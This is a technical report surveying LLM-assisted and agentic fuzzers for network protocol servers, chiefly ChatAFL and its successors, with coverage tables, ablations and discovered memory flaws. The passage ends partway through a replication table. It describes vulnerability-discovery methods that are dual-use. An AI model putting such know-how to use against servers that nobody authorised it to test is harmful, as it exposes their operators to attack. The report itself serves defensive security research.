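# Language-model agents and the fuzzing of network protocols: published systems, results and security implications

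## How protocol fuzzing works and what language models add

Fuzzing tests software with a program, called a fuzzer, that generates large numbers of unusual inputs, runs the software on them and records which ones make it fail. Protocol fuzzing applies this to software that communicates over a network, such as mail servers, video streaming servers and the modems in mobile phones. A protocol is the agreed format and order of the messages that programs exchange, and an implementation is a program that follows it. Most security flaws are in implementations rather than in the protocols themselves. Since 2023, researchers have been adding large language models to protocol fuzzers, first to generate better test inputs and more recently to decide what to test.

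These flaws matter because an attacker can reach them remotely, by sending messages to the server. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of the TLS encryption protocol. OpenSSL failed to check a length properly, and *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the flaw affected over 17% of servers worldwide. In 2015 the security researcher Hanno Böck showed how an ordinary fuzzer could have found it. OpenSSL's maintainers and an attacker could have used the fuzzer equally well, so the skill and machine time that fuzzing requires affect how safe such services are.

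### What a fuzzer does

The term "fuzzing" comes from a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Miller's group fed streams of random characters to Unix command-line programs, and about 24% of the programs crashed, according to *A Survey of Network Protocol Fuzzing* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Most programs now check their input and reject whatever does not parse. A useful test input therefore has to be valid enough to pass the checks but unusual enough to trigger bugs in the code behind them.

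One way to get such inputs is to generate them from a description of the protocol. The description has two parts: a message grammar, which sets out which parts of each message are fixed and which may vary, and a state machine, which sets out the stages of a conversation and the messages that move it from one stage to another. The established tools BooFuzz and Peach work this way. Somebody has to write the description first, usually from an RFC. RFCs are the public documents that specify most internet protocols in prose, often over hundreds of pages. Pham, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2020), in *AFLNET*, point out that writing the description is laborious and error-prone, and that developers misread specifications or add things to them. A fuzzer that follows the document exactly will miss the places where the program departs from it.

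The alternative is mutation, in which the fuzzer starts from seeds (valid examples such as recorded network traffic) and alters them by flipping bits or by deleting and copying blocks of data. This needs no specification, but what the fuzzer can reach depends heavily on the contents of the seeds.

Blind mutation spends most of its time on inputs that all make the program do the same thing. The usual remedy is coverage feedback. The tester compiles the program with small markers at its branches, the points where execution can go one way or another, so that the fuzzer can record which branches each input executes. The fuzzer adds inputs that reach a new branch to its seeds, the starting points for further mutation, and discards most others. AFL, a free fuzzer by Michal Zalewski, made this approach popular. Code coverage, the number or share of branches executed, also serves as a score for comparing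 fuzzers. The score is indirect because a fuzzer must run flawed code to expose the flaw, but running that code does not guarantee that the flaw appears.

### Why servers are harder than file parsers

AFL suits programs that read a file, produce a result and stop. An image viewer follows the same path through its code each time it opens the same image. A server's response to a message, however, depends on the messages before it. A File Transfer Protocol (FTP) server will create a directory for a user who has logged in but refuse the same request from one who has not. To test the code that creates directories, a fuzzer must first send a user name and then the matching password. Jiang and colleagues call these prefix messages. A fuzzer that sends a single message per test tests the server only in its initial state.

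Each message also has to satisfy a strict format, and if a checksum is wrong, the server may drop the message and close the connection. AFL's random bit changes constantly break such formats. Some valid values do not exist until the conversation starts. Many servers issue a session number in an early reply and require it in later requests, so replaying a recorded conversation fails because it contains the old number.

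Servers are also slow to test, because a fuzzer has to send its messages through the network interface, wait until the server is ready for the next one, and reset the server's environment after each conversation. *AFLNet Five Years Later* (Meng, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of around 20 executions a second for the most widely used network fuzzer, whereas fuzzers of small file-reading programs often reach thousands.

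Suppose a toy protocol has ten message types, and a flaw appears only after four particular messages in one particular order. There are 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible sequences of four types, so a fuzzer choosing types at random needs 10,000 conversations on average to hit the right one. At 20 conversations a second, this takes a little over eight minutes. But the fields in each message must also be valid. If they come out right by chance one time in a hundred, the odds of getting both the type and the fields right are one in 1,000 for each message and one in a trillion for all four. The same fuzzer would then need about 1,600 years on average.

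If the fuzzer can detect that the first message got through, it can keep that message and work on the second. The tries then add up instead of multiplying, so four messages take 4,000 tries, or less than four minutes. A recording that already contains the four messages would make the search unnecessary. The toy case makes the problem easier by assuming that the server gives some visible sign of every step forward. Much of the research on protocol fuzzing concerns how to get such a sign from real servers, or how to manage without one.

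### AFLNet and the standard test servers

AFLNet, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2020, extends AFL to whole conversations. Its seeds are recorded exchanges between a real client and the server. AFLNet acts as the client, replays altered versions of the client's messages and reads the server's replies. In FTP and many other protocols, every reply begins with a numeric code that means, for example, "logged in" or "password required". AFLNet treats each new code as a new state and builds a state machine of the server as it runs.

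For each round of tests, AFLNet picks a state to concentrate on, favoring states that few tests have visited or that have led to discoveries before. It takes a recorded conversation that reaches the state and divides it into three parts. It leaves the first part, which leads to the state, unchanged. It alters the middle part by changing bytes or by inserting, replacing, duplicating or deleting whole messages. It then sends the last part unchanged, because the effect of an alteration may show only in later replies. For example, altering the password in an FTP login produces a "not logged in" code, and every later command in the recording then produces the same code. AFLNet keeps the conversation as a seed if its replies are new to the state machine or if it executes a new branch of the program.

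In the original experiments, Pham and colleagues ran AFLNet 20 times for 24 hours each on an FTP server and on Live555, a video streaming server. AFLNet covered 58% more branches than BooFuzz on the FTP server and 64% more on Live555, although BooFuzz had a detailed description of each protocol. Compared with a version of AFL that could send network traffic but ignored states, AFLNet covered 121% more branches on the FTP server but only 3.5% more on Live555, and the Live555 difference could be due to chance. Tracking states helped less on Live555 because it needs shorter message exchanges.

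AFLNet also found two previously unknown flaws in Live555, both rated critical, and the maintainer patched them quickly. AFLNet reached one of them through a direct transition between two stages of the conversation that the official standard does not contain. BooFuzz followed the standard, so it could not make that transition. A language model that has learned the standard may also omit such transitions when it supplies the description of a protocol.

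How much the states themselves contribute is less clear than the early results suggested. Meng and colleagues, a group that includes AFLNet's creators, later tested AFLNet's components separately on twelve servers, with ten 24-hour runs each. Adding state feedback to code feedback raised state coverage (the number of distinct stages, or moves between them, that the tests reached) by an average of 3,567%, but raised code coverage by only 0.01%. Two servers, OpenSSH and the name server DNSmasq, account for nearly all of the gain in state coverage, and the average gain across the other ten was about 72%. On OpenSSH the tool counted about 30,000 states, which can hardly all be meaningful stages of a conversation. Meng and colleagues' explanation is that reply codes only roughly represent what is happening inside the server. State feedback did help when code feedback was unavailable, beating unguided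 fuzzing on six of the twelve servers.

Some protocols have no reply codes. Natella's *StateAFL* (2021) explains that AFLNet's developers then had to construct substitutes from other fields, using their own knowledge of the protocol. StateAFL avoids this by inferring the state from the server's memory. AFLNet needs a small piece of custom code for every protocol, even the easy ones, which is one reason outside contributors added 12 of the 17 protocols it supported by late 2024.

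The twelve servers come from *ProFuzzBench* (2021), a benchmark by Natella and Pham that packages open-source servers for popular protocols with tools to automate the experiments. Researchers now usually compare protocol fuzzers on this benchmark. AFLNet is the usual baseline, and *APFuzz* (2026) still uses it. A known weakness of the benchmark is that it measures only code coverage. *Is Stateful Fuzzing Really Challenging?* (2024) argues that high code coverage does not imply high state coverage, and Meng and colleagues found no obvious correlation between the two. A fuzzer that reports many more states than AFLNet has therefore not necessarily tested more of the program, and a gain in either measure does not necessarily mean that the fuzzer finds more flaws.

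### How a fuzzer recognises a failure

Every fuzzer needs an oracle, a rule for deciding that something went wrong. The simplest oracle is a crash. But much network software is written in C or C++, where a program can read or write memory it should not touch without crashing. With the Heartbleed bug, for example, the server returned stray contents of its memory but otherwise behaved normally.

A memory-error detector, or sanitizer, makes such errors visible. The compiler inserts checks around the program's use of memory, and the program stops with a report at the first illegal access. This turns a silent error into a crash that the fuzzer can record, but it slows the tests. Sanitizers do not detect logic errors. A server that admits a user without a password may never misuse its memory, and a fuzzer equipped only with a sanitizer would then miss the flaw. Detecting such flaws requires an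 oracle written for the purpose. For example, to find servers that attackers could use to multiply traffic, Zhang and colleagues describe a rule that compares the size of the replies with the size of the requests.

### What a language model might supply

*Large Language Model guided Protocol Fuzzing* (Meng, Mirchev and colleagues, 2024) describes three gaps that remain in fuzzers like AFLNet, then introduces ChatAFL, a fuzzer that queries a language model for message formats and next messages. First, the seeds are few and similar. The benchmark's recordings for Live555 contain only four of the ten request types that its protocol defines, and the researchers found none of the missing six in the seeds that AFLNet and a rival fuzzer had produced from these recordings. Second, the fuzzer has no description of the message format, so it cannot swap one well-formed field for another or compose a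 new type of message. Third, it has no map of the possible states, so it cannot aim for states it has not yet seen.

The basic reason to use language models for public protocols is that they were trained on the RFCs, which contain the missing information. This reason is weaker for undocumented protocols, where someone must first work out the formats from traffic or from the programs that use them, a task known as protocol reverse engineering.

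The term "LLM fuzzer" is too broad, because researchers use models in quite different roles. *5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an agent that runs the whole test loop on 5G phones, distinguishes three approaches. In conventional fuzzing, such as AFLNet, human experts fix the strategy in advance and ordinary code carries it out. In LLM-assisted fuzzing, a model handles one component, such as the seeds or the grammars, while ordinary code still runs the loop. In agentic fuzzing, the model plans the tests, runs them through tools, reads the results and chooses what to try next. A rough way to tell the last two apart is to imagine switching off the model. An LLM-assisted fuzzer would keep running with poorer inputs, but an agentic one could no longer choose its next test.

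Most published systems are LLM-assisted. *MultiFuzz* (2025) lists five earlier ones and describes their models as assistants for extracting grammars, producing seeds and altering inputs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) criticises such systems for using models as auxiliaries while coverage feedback still steers the search. Park and Yun use "agentic fuzzing" more narrowly than this report does, to mean agents that start from a past bug, reason about where in the source code the same mistake might recur, and write a test to check. The word "agent" also varies in meaning. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 papers and found it applied to anything from a single model with tools to teams of models with separate planners and critics.

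The distinction affects how to read the results. An LLM-assisted fuzzer inherits the coverage feedback, mutation and test machinery of the tool it extends. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) argues that any claim of better coverage has to separate the model's contribution from that of these inherited components. Researchers can do this if they can run the same fuzzer with and without the model. It is harder for an agentic system, because removing the model leaves no working fuzzer for comparison. A good result may also depend as much on the tools the designers provided as on the model's choices.

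## ChatAFL: a fuzzer that asks a model for formats and next messages

Much of the later work on LLM-assisted protocol fuzzing builds on ChatAFL, which Meng and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2024. ChatAFL adds a language model to AFLNet at three points. The model was GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the experiments are weak evidence of what models can do now. They are still useful because the researchers tested the model's knowledge separately from the fuzzer, then tested the fuzzer with and without each addition.

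### Testing GPT-3.5 on a streaming protocol

Before building the fuzzer, the researchers checked whether GPT-3.5 could supply what AFLNet lacks. They chose the Real Time Streaming Protocol (RTSP), which media players use to tell a server to start, pause or stop a stream, and used Live555 as the server. RTSP has a 92-page RFC and a state machine with four states: initial, ready, playing and recording.

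Two authors spent a total of eight hours reading the RFC and writing message grammars for its ten types of client request by hand. The team then asked the model for the same grammars 50 times. Each of the ten types appeared in more than 40 of the answers. For nine types, the model's grammar always matched the handwritten one. For the tenth, the request to play a stream, 15 answers left out an optional field that specifies which part to play. The model also made up two request types, but each appeared in only one answer, so such errors are easy to filter out by asking several times.

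Next, the researchers had the model write ten requests of each type and insert them into a recorded conversation. It put 99 of the 100 requests in a place that the protocol allows. Live555 accepted only 55% of the requests outright and rejected the rest for reasons largely outside the model's control. About 20% were requests to announce or record a stream, which the RFC defines but Live555 does not support. The remaining 24.5% contained the wrong session number, because the model had no access to the one that the server had issued. The server accepted all of these once the researchers inserted the right number. Meng and colleagues gave the share of correct messages as about 80% in their conference slides, presumably because they counted the requests that failed only on the session number.

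The last test was about the order of messages. The researchers gave the model the record of a conversation that had reached one of the four states and asked, 100 times for each state, for a request that would move the server to a different state. The model succeeded 81% of the time from the initial state, 74% from ready, 89% from playing and 69% from recording. Most of its other answers were requests that the server would accept without changing state, and between 1% and 10% were out of place. In the RFC's state machine, two or three of the ten request types lead out of any given state, so choosing a type at random would succeed 20% to 30% of the time. Live555 cannot record, so at least the figure for recording must measure agreement with the RFC and not the server's behavior.

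In all of these tests, the researchers gave the model the protocol's name and some example messages but not the RFC, so it had to rely on what it had learned about the protocol in training.

### What ChatAFL adds to AFLNet

Before fuzzing starts, ChatAFL asks the model for the grammar of every request type in the protocol. The query includes two worked examples so that the model answers in a format the fuzzer can parse, with each message's fixed keywords written out and blanks where the values go. ChatAFL asks five times and keeps what most of the answers agree on. If the model lists only some of the request types, ChatAFL asks again for the others. In the published query for RTSP, one of the two examples is itself an RTSP message, so RTSP may have been a slightly easier case than a protocol with no example in the query.

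When ChatAFL alters a message, it looks up the grammar for that type of request and changes only the values in the blanks. This preserves the keywords that AFLNet's random edits often damage. ChatAFL still makes some random edits, though less often, because malformed messages can reach code that valid ones do not. If ChatAFL has no grammar for a message, it may alter any part of the message.

ChatAFL also saves time by fetching the grammars once and reusing them. A query to a model takes far longer than a random edit, which limits how often a fuzzer can make one. ChatFuzz, an earlier fuzzer for other kinds of software, instead had a model rewrite individual test inputs.

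ChatAFL also uses the model to improve the seeds. It compares the request types in the grammars with those in the recorded conversations, and asks the model to add whichever types are missing. The model inserts two at a time into an existing conversation, which keeps the conversations from growing too long. It can copy details such as the session number from the surrounding messages. A server in ordinary use would issue a new session number each time, but the benchmark's servers run with their sources of randomness switched off, as *StateAFL* explains, so copying may well be enough to get the number right there.

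During fuzzing, ChatAFL calls the model only when progress stalls. After 512 message sequences in a row without new coverage, it sends the model the conversation so far, including the server's replies, and asks for a request that would move the server to a new state. If the client has just set up a stream, for example, the model will probably propose playing or recording it. ChatAFL uses the proposed request in place of the messages that AFLNet would have altered. To limit the cost, the researchers capped unsuccessful queries at 128. They set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, to 1.5 for these queries because a stalled search benefits from variety. For grammars and seeds they used 0.5, since a low temperature suits questions with one right answer.

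The manual work took the researchers one hour, which they spent on the worked examples used for every protocol. To test another protocol from the benchmark, they only had to change the protocol's name in the query.

### Results on six servers

Meng and colleagues tested ChatAFL on six servers from ProFuzzBench: Live555 for streaming media, ProFTPD and PureFTPD for transferring files, Kamailio for routing internet phone calls, Exim for email and forked-daapd for sharing music. These servers use all five of the benchmark's text-based protocols, in which messages consist of readable words and numbers. Meng and colleagues left out the benchmark's binary protocols, such as those for encrypted connections. *StateAFL* lists 13 servers in the benchmark, five of which use a binary protocol.

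The researchers compared ChatAFL with AFLNet and a variant of NSFuzz, which recognizes states differently. They ran each fuzzer ten times for 24 hours on each server. Qin, Hu and colleagues (2022) observed in *NSFuzz* that network servers usually store their current state in a program variable. NSFuzz analyzes the source code to find such variables and adds markers that report their values to the fuzzer. In early tests, its creators measured up to 20% more coverage than with existing network fuzzers. In the ChatAFL experiment, however, the variant covered fewer branches than AFLNet on four of the six servers.

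The table shows the average number of transitions (moves between states) and branches that AFLNet and ChatAFL covered.

| Server | Transitions, AFLNet | Transitions, ChatAFL | Change | Branches, AFLNet | Branches, ChatAFL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live555 | 83.8 | 160.0 | +91.0% | 2,860 | 2,928 | +2.4% |
| ProFTPD | 172.6 | 246.7 | +42.9% | 4,763 | 5,143 | +8.0% |
| PureFTPD | 216.9 | 281.8 | +29.9% | 1,056 | 1,134 | +7.4% |
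| Kamailio | 99.9 | 130.0 | +30.1% | 9,404 | 10,064 | +7.0% |
| Exim | 62.7 | 108.4 | +73.0% | 3,648 | 3,789 | +3.9% |
| forked-daapd | 21.4 | 25.4 | +18.7% | 2,227 | 2,365 | +6.2% |
| Average change | | | +47.6% | | | +5.8% |

Against NSFuzz, ChatAFL covered 42.7% more transitions and 6.7% more branches on average.

ChatAFL's gains in branch coverage over AFLNet are small but consistent. On five of the six servers, every ChatAFL run covered more branches than every AFLNet run. On the sixth, PureFTPD, a randomly chosen ChatAFL run had a 91% chance of covering more branches than a randomly chosen AFLNet run. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

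ChatAFL was also faster, needing on average about a sixth of the time to cover as many branches as AFLNet covered in 24 hours. For transitions, the researchers report an average speed-up of 48 times, but this is mostly due to Live555, where the speed-up was 229 times. The median speed-up for transitions across the six servers was about six times. On Live555, ChatAFL matched AFLNet's final number of branches after about two and a half hours, then added only 68 more in the remaining 21 and a half hours. A tester with little machine time would therefore benefit more from ChatAFL than one who can run a fuzzer for days.

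These numbers can be compared only with others from the same experiment. In the later study of AFLNet's components, Meng and colleagues measured an average of 5,324 branches for AFLNet on ProFTPD, which is more than ChatAFL's total in the table. On Exim the average was 2,922, far fewer than the 3,648 in the table. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different versions of the servers. The differences between the studies are as large as the effect measured in the ChatAFL paper, so a new fuzzer has to be run alongside the old one.

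### Which additions helped

Because ChatAFL extends AFLNet, the researchers could switch on its additions one at a time. With grammars alone, it covered 3.0% more branches than AFLNet on average. Enriching the seeds as well raised the gain to 3.9%, and also querying the model when fuzzing stalled raised it to 5.8%.

Grammars raised branch coverage by 6.7% on PureFTPD, but by only 0.6% on Kamailio and 0.3% on Live555. The researchers found that Kamailio and Live555 both accept messages with missing or incorrect fields, so keeping messages valid helped little. More accurate grammars would hardly have changed this, since GPT-3.5's grammars for RTSP were already almost all correct.

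On the other four servers, the average gain from grammars was larger but less reliable. The chance that a run with grammars would beat an ordinary AFLNet run ranged from 52% on Exim to 68% on forked-daapd. ChatAFL beat AFLNet nearly every time only when it used all three additions.

Richer seeds added 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points on Live555, ProFTPD and Kamailio. On the other three servers they added at most 0.3 points, because the benchmark's recordings for those servers already contained nearly every type of request. The queries during stalls added between 0.7 points (on PureFTPD) and 4.8 points (on Kamailio).

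The researchers enabled the additions in one fixed order, so the figures do not show how much the seeds or the queries would achieve alone. They also did not run AFLNet with handwritten grammars or with extra conversations that a person had recorded, either of which might have produced similar gains. The experiment shows that information about formats and message types is useful, and that GPT-3.5 could supply it without anyone spending a day reading the RFC.

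### Why 91% more transitions meant only 2.4% more branches

The two servers with the largest gains in transitions, Live555 and Exim, had the smallest gains in branches. On Live555, ChatAFL nearly doubled the number of transitions while adding 68 branches to AFLNet's 2,860.

Both results can be true because the researchers followed AFLNet in counting every distinct reply code as a state. They did this because they had no correct state machine for each server to measure against. A transition is then one reply code followed by another. In an average run on Live555, AFLNet saw 10 different codes and ChatAFL saw 14.2. Ten codes allow at most 10 × 10 = 100 transitions and 14 codes allow 14 × 14 = 196, so four more codes nearly double the number of possible transitions. AFLNet found about 84% of the transitions possible with its codes, and ChatAFL found about 80%. The 91% rise in transitions is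 roughly what the four extra codes alone would produce.

A server may need only a few lines of code to produce a new reply code. Suppose it rejects a certain kind of request with an error code that the fuzzer has not seen before. The lines that produce the error add a handful of branches the first time they run. But the error can follow a successful login, a failed login or another error, and each combination counts as a new transition even though the server runs the same lines each time.

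There is also direct evidence that reply codes are a poor guide to a server's state. Natella compared AFLNet's states with the memory of LightFTP, a small file server, and found that five different reply codes corresponded to the same state in memory. This can happen because a reply code describes the outcome of the latest request, whether or not that request changed anything that affects later ones. Qin and colleagues give an example of the opposite error. Another file server, Bftpd, can send the same error code at three different stages of a conversation, so AFLNet would count them as one.

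Kamailio is the most extreme case. *StateAFL* reports that the server, in its default configuration, routes each message by that message's contents and keeps no record of earlier ones, so Natella's fuzzer found only one real state. ChatAFL recorded 17 states and 130 transitions on Kamailio, which cannot be stages of a conversation if the configuration was the same. The queries during stalls, which ask for a request that leads to a new state, also had their largest effect on this server. They probably helped by supplying new, well-formed requests, which would be useful whether or not the server has states.

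For Live555, better state coverage may have had little room to increase code coverage. In Natella's experiments, a fuzzer that ignored states covered about as much of Live555 in 24 hours as AFLNet and StateAFL did. Natella suggests that the behavior of such servers depends mostly on the current message. The percentages are also not enough to tell how much reachable code remains, so an additional 2.4% could be most of what AFLNet had missed or a small part of it.

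Branch coverage does not record the order of events. Some flaws appear only when the server runs code the fuzzer has already covered in an unusual order, so the fuzzer can come much closer to finding them without covering any new branches.

### The flaws that ChatAFL found

To look for unknown flaws, the researchers ran all three fuzzers on recent versions of the six servers, again ten times for 24 hours each. They used a memory-error detector as the oracle, so the experiment could not reveal logic errors. ChatAFL found nine previously unknown flaws. NSFuzz found four of these, and AFLNet found three of those four. Neither found any others, so five flaws were found only by ChatAFL.

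Seven of the nine flaws were in Live555, the server on which ChatAFL had its smallest gain in branch coverage. The researchers judged seven of the nine potentially critical for security. By the time they submitted the paper, the developers had confirmed seven and fixed three. Because most of the flaws were in one program, the totals of nine, four and three are weak evidence of how the fuzzers would rank on other servers.

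Meng and colleagues analyzed one of the fixed flaws in Live555 in detail. The server freed a piece of memory when a client paused a stream, then used that memory again when the client resumed playing. To expose the flaw, a fuzzer had to set up a stream, play it, pause it and play it again.

The pause request is one of the six types missing from the benchmark's recordings, and neither AFLNet nor NSFuzz had produced it by altering other messages. This is not surprising, because a fuzzer that overwrites five bytes at random has about one chance in 1.1 trillion of spelling a particular five-letter keyword. It also gets no sign that it is getting closer, since the server rejects a nearly correct keyword like any other unknown word.

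ChatAFL did not depend on such luck, because the model had added pause requests to the seeds before fuzzing began. The other additions probably helped too. During a stall, the model could propose pausing a stream that was playing, and the grammars made alterations less likely to damage one of the four messages and break the sequence. The researchers did not repeat the search for flaws with individual additions switched off, so it is unknown how much each contributed to this discovery.

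Finding the flaw did not require sophisticated insight from the model, since people often pause videos and the pause request is in the RFC. If a tester had recorded one session with a pause, AFLNet would have had the missing message and might also have found the flaw. But the recordings in a widely used benchmark lacked that message, and ChatAFL detected the gap automatically by comparing the seeds with a list of request types.

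Another of the fixed flaws, in how Live555 handles requests to set up a stream, is now listed in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities. Debian's page *CVE-2023-37117* lists it as fixed in the Linux distribution's current development versions.

### Text protocols and training data

Meng and colleagues designed ChatAFL for text-based protocols with public RFCs. Its grammars are templates of keywords and blanks, which suit a protocol like RTSP, where each field has a readable name. Programs often identify a field in a binary message by its position, and one field may give the length of another. ChatAFL's templates do not capture such relations. *APFuzz* later used language models to identify the fields of binary messages so the fuzzer could alter them one at a time.

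ChatAFL relies on what the model learned in training, so the researchers expect it to do less well on proprietary protocols whose specifications the model has not seen. They did not test any such protocol. The five protocols in their experiment are all widely used, and the internet contains many programs, tutorials and recorded sessions for them in addition to the RFCs. The experiments cannot show which of these sources GPT-3.5 drew on, so its nearly perfect grammars for RTSP are not evidence that it could work out formats from an unfamiliar specification.

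## Later fuzzers tested on the same open-source servers

ChatAFL relied on what GPT-3.5 had learned in training about well-known text protocols. Later systems give the model additional material, such as the RFC, the server's source code or the messages themselves, and some call the model far less often. Several papers on these later systems also report new runs of ChatAFL by researchers who did not build it, and these runs are the best available check on its original results.

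### Looking up the RFC instead of remembering it

*MultiFuzz* keeps ChatAFL's three additions but assigns each one to a small team of agents, meaning models with assigned roles and tools. Its developers expected a model to invent fewer details if it could look up the RFC instead of recalling it. They split the RTSP RFC into paragraphs by hand and had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the relevant ones as 445 short statements. The same model grouped the statements by topic, and the developers stored the groups in a database that can be searched by similarity of meaning.

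In MultiFuzz, a retrieval agent fetches passages relevant to a task and passes them to the other agents. Teams of agents handle ChatAFL's three kinds of query at the same points in the run. In the team that handles stalls, one agent also checks whether any published flaw in the server is relevant. AFLNet's ordinary code still runs the fuzzing loop, so MultiFuzz counts as LLM-assisted fuzzing even though it uses agents.

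The developers ran MultiFuzz, ChatAFL, AFLNet and NSFuzz on Live555, three times each for 24 hours. MultiFuzz covered 2,940 branches on average and ChatAFL 2,913, a difference of 0.9%. ChatAFL's three runs ranged from 2,850 to 2,998 branches, and the best of them covered more than any other run in the experiment. MultiFuzz covered more branches in six of the nine possible pairings of a MultiFuzz run with a ChatAFL run. The two were also close in transitions, at 163 for MultiFuzz and 160 for ChatAFL.

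This is very weak evidence that agents or retrieval help. RTSP is also a poor protocol for testing retrieval, because GPT-3.5 could already reproduce its message formats almost perfectly, and retrieval should help more with a protocol that the model reproduces badly. MultiFuzz used newer models than GPT-3.5, so any real gain could have come from them. Its developers tried several models for each task and kept the most effective. They name no test server other than Live555, so they probably chose the models on the same server they used for the comparison, which would favor MultiFuzz.

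### Having the model write a generator

*LLM-Assisted Model-Based Fuzzing of Protocol Implementations* (Huang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) presents ChatFuMe, which asks a language model for a program instead of messages. The model receives a list of the protocol's message types, picks the few that matter most for testing, works out which may follow which, and writes a short program that produces random sequences of them. A separate program, prepared in advance, fills in the contents of each message.

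Ordinary code can then produce millions of tests without further calls to the language model. After every 20,000 to 50,000 sequences, ChatFuMe sends statistics on which messages failed and asks the model whether to add or remove a message type. It also occasionally restarts from the original selection, in case the changes have not helped.

Huang and colleagues ran ChatFuMe with GPT-4o-mini for five hours on each of five programs and report 12 potential bugs in three of them. In their abstract, they call all 12 "vulnerabilities", but only one crashed its program, while the other 11 caused errors without a crash. They reported all 12 to the developers for confirmation.

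They also compared ChatFuMe with FUME, a fuzzer with a handwritten model of MQTT, a protocol that sensors and other connected devices use to exchange messages. ChatFuMe produced more tests than FUME in each of three one-hour runs, but fewer distinct ones in the third (about 900,000 against 926,000). On another MQTT server, ChatFuMe took 25.7 minutes on average to cause a first crash and FUME took 28.2. ChatFuMe's times ranged from 16 to 36 minutes, so a gap of two and a half minutes over three runs is weak evidence that it is faster. The more interesting result is that a cheap model's program did about as well as the handmade one, though ChatFuMe borrowed FUME's code for filling in the messages.

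To compare costs, Huang and colleagues ran ChatFuMe and ChatAFL for one hour each on OwnTone, the current name of forked-daapd, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for both. ChatFuMe used 5,980 tokens, the fragments of text that providers bill for, in 16 calls. ChatAFL used about 36 times as many, 216,596 tokens in 160 calls.

These figures compare usage rather than flaws found. ChatFuMe found no new flaws in OwnTone. The researchers could not compare the two fuzzers' tests, because ChatAFL saves only those that reach new code and ChatFuMe does not measure coverage. The usage count appears to exclude the program of just over 100 lines that ChatGPT wrote beforehand to fill in this protocol's messages. ChatAFL requests its grammars and seeds at the start and limits unsuccessful queries, so multiplying its first hour's usage by 24 would probably overstate its usage over a day.

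At two dollars per million tokens, for example, the hour would cost about 43 cents with ChatAFL and one cent with ChatFuMe. The saving would matter to someone who tests many programs or uses a much more expensive model. For a single server, both sums are trivial compared with the cost of a person's time to set up the test.

### Reading the source code

Real servers differ from the RFCs that describe what they should do. *Unleashing the Power of LLM to Infer State Machine* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the RFC for IKEv2, a protocol for setting up encrypted connections, with four programs that implement it. The RFC defines 8 states and 17 transitions, while the programs had between 8 and 22 states and between 19 and 65 transitions. A language model that reproduced the RFC exactly would therefore still describe some of these programs poorly.

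ProtocolGPT has GPT-4 infer the state machine from the source code before any fuzzing. GPT-4 could take in only 8,192 tokens at a time, and the programs ranged from about 85,000 to 5.6 million tokens, so much of the design is about choosing what the model reads. A keyword search picks out the code that deals with states, and ProtocolGPT splits it at the boundaries of functions and other structures. It then retrieves the relevant pieces for each query. GPT-4 returns the states and message types, then the transitions out of each state in turn. ProtocolGPT repeats the process 20 times and keeps only what appears in more than 80% of the answers.

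Three experts spent over 72 hours building reference state machines for six protocols. On average, 91.4% of the transitions that ProtocolGPT listed were correct, and it found 87.1% of those in the reference. For GPT-4 without the source code, the figures were 35.8% and 24.1%. ProtocolGPT did worst on RTSP, where it listed 17 transitions, 12 of them correct, and the reference had 22. The six test cases came from five programs, one of which supplied two versions of TLS. The researchers chose programs that define their states explicitly in the code, which ProtocolGPT requires.

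ProtocolGPT's precision depended mostly on which code it retrieved. When it retrieved pieces cut without regard to syntax, precision fell to 22.6%, lower than with no code at all. Cutting at sensible boundaries raised it to 50.4%, and adding the keyword search raised it to 91.4%. Experts had supplied some of the keywords, so the 91.4% partly reflects human knowledge of the protocols. Current models can read far more code at once and may need less of this help.

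Wei and colleagues then turned the state machines into seeds for AFLNet and ran it five times for 24 hours on each program. AFLNet covered 22% to 32% more code with these seeds than with seeds from four other methods: GPT-4 alone, a tool that reads RFCs, and two that analyze network traffic. It also found 18 known flaws and two new ones, which the developer confirmed. With the other seeds it found only five of the known flaws. Both new flaws were in the RTSP server, whose state machine ProtocolGPT had inferred least accurately, so an incomplete state machine can still produce useful seeds.

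### Finding the fields in binary messages

ChatAFL's templates do not fit binary protocols. For these, *APFuzz* gives a language model recorded messages as strings of binary digits and asks for the name, position and length of each field, once, before fuzzing starts. Roughly half the time, the fuzzer then changes only one field of a message. Otherwise it uses AFLNet's usual random changes.

The researchers compared the model's answers with fields they had identified by hand, averaging the results over five attempts. For DNS, the protocol that translates website names into numerical addresses, the model identified 67% of the fields exactly, or 93% counting those it split or merged with neighboring ones. The exact figure was 52% for TLS, 18% for SSH, which is used for remote logins, and between 6% and 20% for DICOM, a protocol for medical images. These protocols are all public, so the low figures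 cast doubt on how well models remember binary formats, even those with freely available documentation. The researchers argue that wrong answers do little harm because the fuzzer soon discards unproductive tests.

APFuzz covered 10.0% more branches than AFLNet on average across 13 ProFuzzBench servers, each fuzzed five times for 24 hours. NSFuzz, which uses no language model, covered 8.6% more than AFLNet. On the five servers that use binary protocols, where knowing the message fields should help most, APFuzz covered 9.8% more. HNPFuzzer, which mainly speeds up the exchange of messages between fuzzer and server, covered 8.9% more on the same five.

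Most of both gains came from the DNS server, where APFuzz gained 35.9% and HNPFuzzer 34.0%. On the SSH and DICOM servers, APFuzz covered about 2% fewer branches than AFLNet. APFuzz also runs faster than AFLNet and tracks the server's state in a new way, without using a language model for either. The researchers did not test APFuzz without the field information, so the model's contribution could be close to zero.

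### ChatAFL in other hands

No one appears to have published a dedicated replication of ChatAFL's experiments. The closest substitute is the *APFuzz* experiment, which includes all six original servers. The table shows how far ChatAFL was ahead of or behind AFLNet in each experiment.

| Server | Branches, original | Branches, APFuzz experiment | Transitions, original | Transitions, APFuzz experiment |
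|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live555 | +2.4% | −0.5% | +91.0% | +50.4% |
| ProFTPD | +8.0% | −6.7% | +42.9% | +27.5% |
| PureFTPD | +7.4% | −9.6% | +29.9% | +13.6% |
| Kamailio | +7.0% | −24.2% | +30.1% | +30.4% |
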